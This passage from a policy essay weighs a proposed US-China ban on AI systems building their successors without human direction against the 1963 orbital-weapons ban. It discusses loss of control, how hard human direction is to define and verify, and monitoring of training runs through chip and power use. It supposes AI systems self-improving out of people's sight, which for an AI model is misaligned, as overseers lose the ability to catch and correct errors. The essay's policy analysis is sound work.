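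Trump did not treat the attack as a reason to accept limits. On 24 September, hours before he met Xi, he wrote of super intelligence that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Later that day, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Eight weeks later, Trump announced joint guardrails and said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ considers the announcement a new move for him. It followed a series of technical outages in the United States, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and midterm elections in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited data centre construction.

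His position has therefore moved, but not far. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" and still promised to reject global rules that would hold it back. The missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev personally, since either could have started a nuclear war by misjudging the other. In 2026 the best-known victim was a company, and its attackers came from an American company's test systems. That attack therefore gave neither president a reason to fear the other.

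Such openings may not last. Hatz's review includes a study of 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving control of atomic energy to an international body. The proposal failed as the Cold War intensified. The 1963 opening lasted long enough for the two governments to reach an agreement because they chose a small one they could finish in weeks.

### A ban on AI that builds its successors

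Suppose the United States and China wanted to ban companies and agencies from letting an AI system design and train its successor without human direction. People worried about losing control of AI have a particular reason to want this rule, because if each system built a more capable one this way, mistakes could pass from one generation to the next before anyone noticed. The ban can also be stated easily in one sentence, like the 1963 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

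"Human direction" is hard to define. If a company's AI system proposes a thousand changes to its own design, tests them, chooses the best and uses them to train a new model, one government might say that people direct this work only if they approve each experiment. Another might accept a single approval before the training begins, or a signature before the company releases the result. The strictest of these interpretations would stop much of the automation that companies want, while the loosest would let them automate everything except the final approval.

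In 1967 the US government interpreted the ban on orbital weapons loosely enough to allow the Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS) missile. Governments under commercial pressure would probably interpret a requirement for human direction of AI loosely too.

The table compares the two bans.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 | AI that builds successors without human direction, 2026 |
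|---|---|---|
| Low cost of restraint | **Holds.** The United States had no programme to give up, according to Buono. | **Fails.** Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", Frudd reports. |
| Agreement before the capability exists | **Partly holds.** Nobody had put a bomb in orbit, but Buono notes that Soviet rockets could probably lift one. | **Partly holds.** Wang's essay, as VOA reports it, treats a handover to AI as something researchers can still avoid. |
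| Governments able to bind the main actors | **Holds.** Governments ran or paid for the weapons studies that Buono describes. | **Partly holds.** Six American companies have accepted outside auditors, according to Mediafax, but only under a voluntary accord. |
| Cheating visible or too small to matter | **Holds.** An adviser whom Porteous quotes saw reason to worry only at 100 objects or more. | **Fails.** Hatz lists AI's digital form, which is hard to detect, among its differences from nuclear technology. |
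| Working scientific channel | **Partly holds.** Bulkeley found that Soviet scientists shared little about rockets and satellites. | **Partly holds.** Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times, but has announced no results. |
| Political opening after a shared scare | **Holds.** Buono links the ban to the Cuban missile crisis. | **Partly holds.** Roytburg describes a proposal to share incident reports alongside Trump's public refusal of new limits. |

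The second row is the hardest to judge. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, so the ban would have to halt a practice that is already partly under way, while the 1963 ban only had to prevent one from starting. The entry would change to "fails" if a company let a system carry out the whole process and people only learned the result. Outsiders might not be able to tell this apart from a training run that people had directed.

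The two failures also make each other worse. A country that secretly let AI systems build their own successors might gain far more than Moscow would have gained by hiding a few bombs in orbit, so its rival would want much better checks than the superpowers had. Counting chips could not provide those checks, because the forbidden and permitted work would use the same machines. Inspectors would have to rely on the company's own records to learn whether a person or an AI had made each decision.

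A narrower rule would be easier to agree on. The two governments could require a named person to approve every training run above a certain size, and tell each other when one begins. Companies could go on automating the research in between, so the rule would be a small burden on them. Monitors could look for large unannounced runs by comparing the announced ones with the chips and power that each data centre uses. The rule would still permit most of what worries its supporters, much as the 1963 ban kept bombs out of orbit but left thousands of missiles on the ground.
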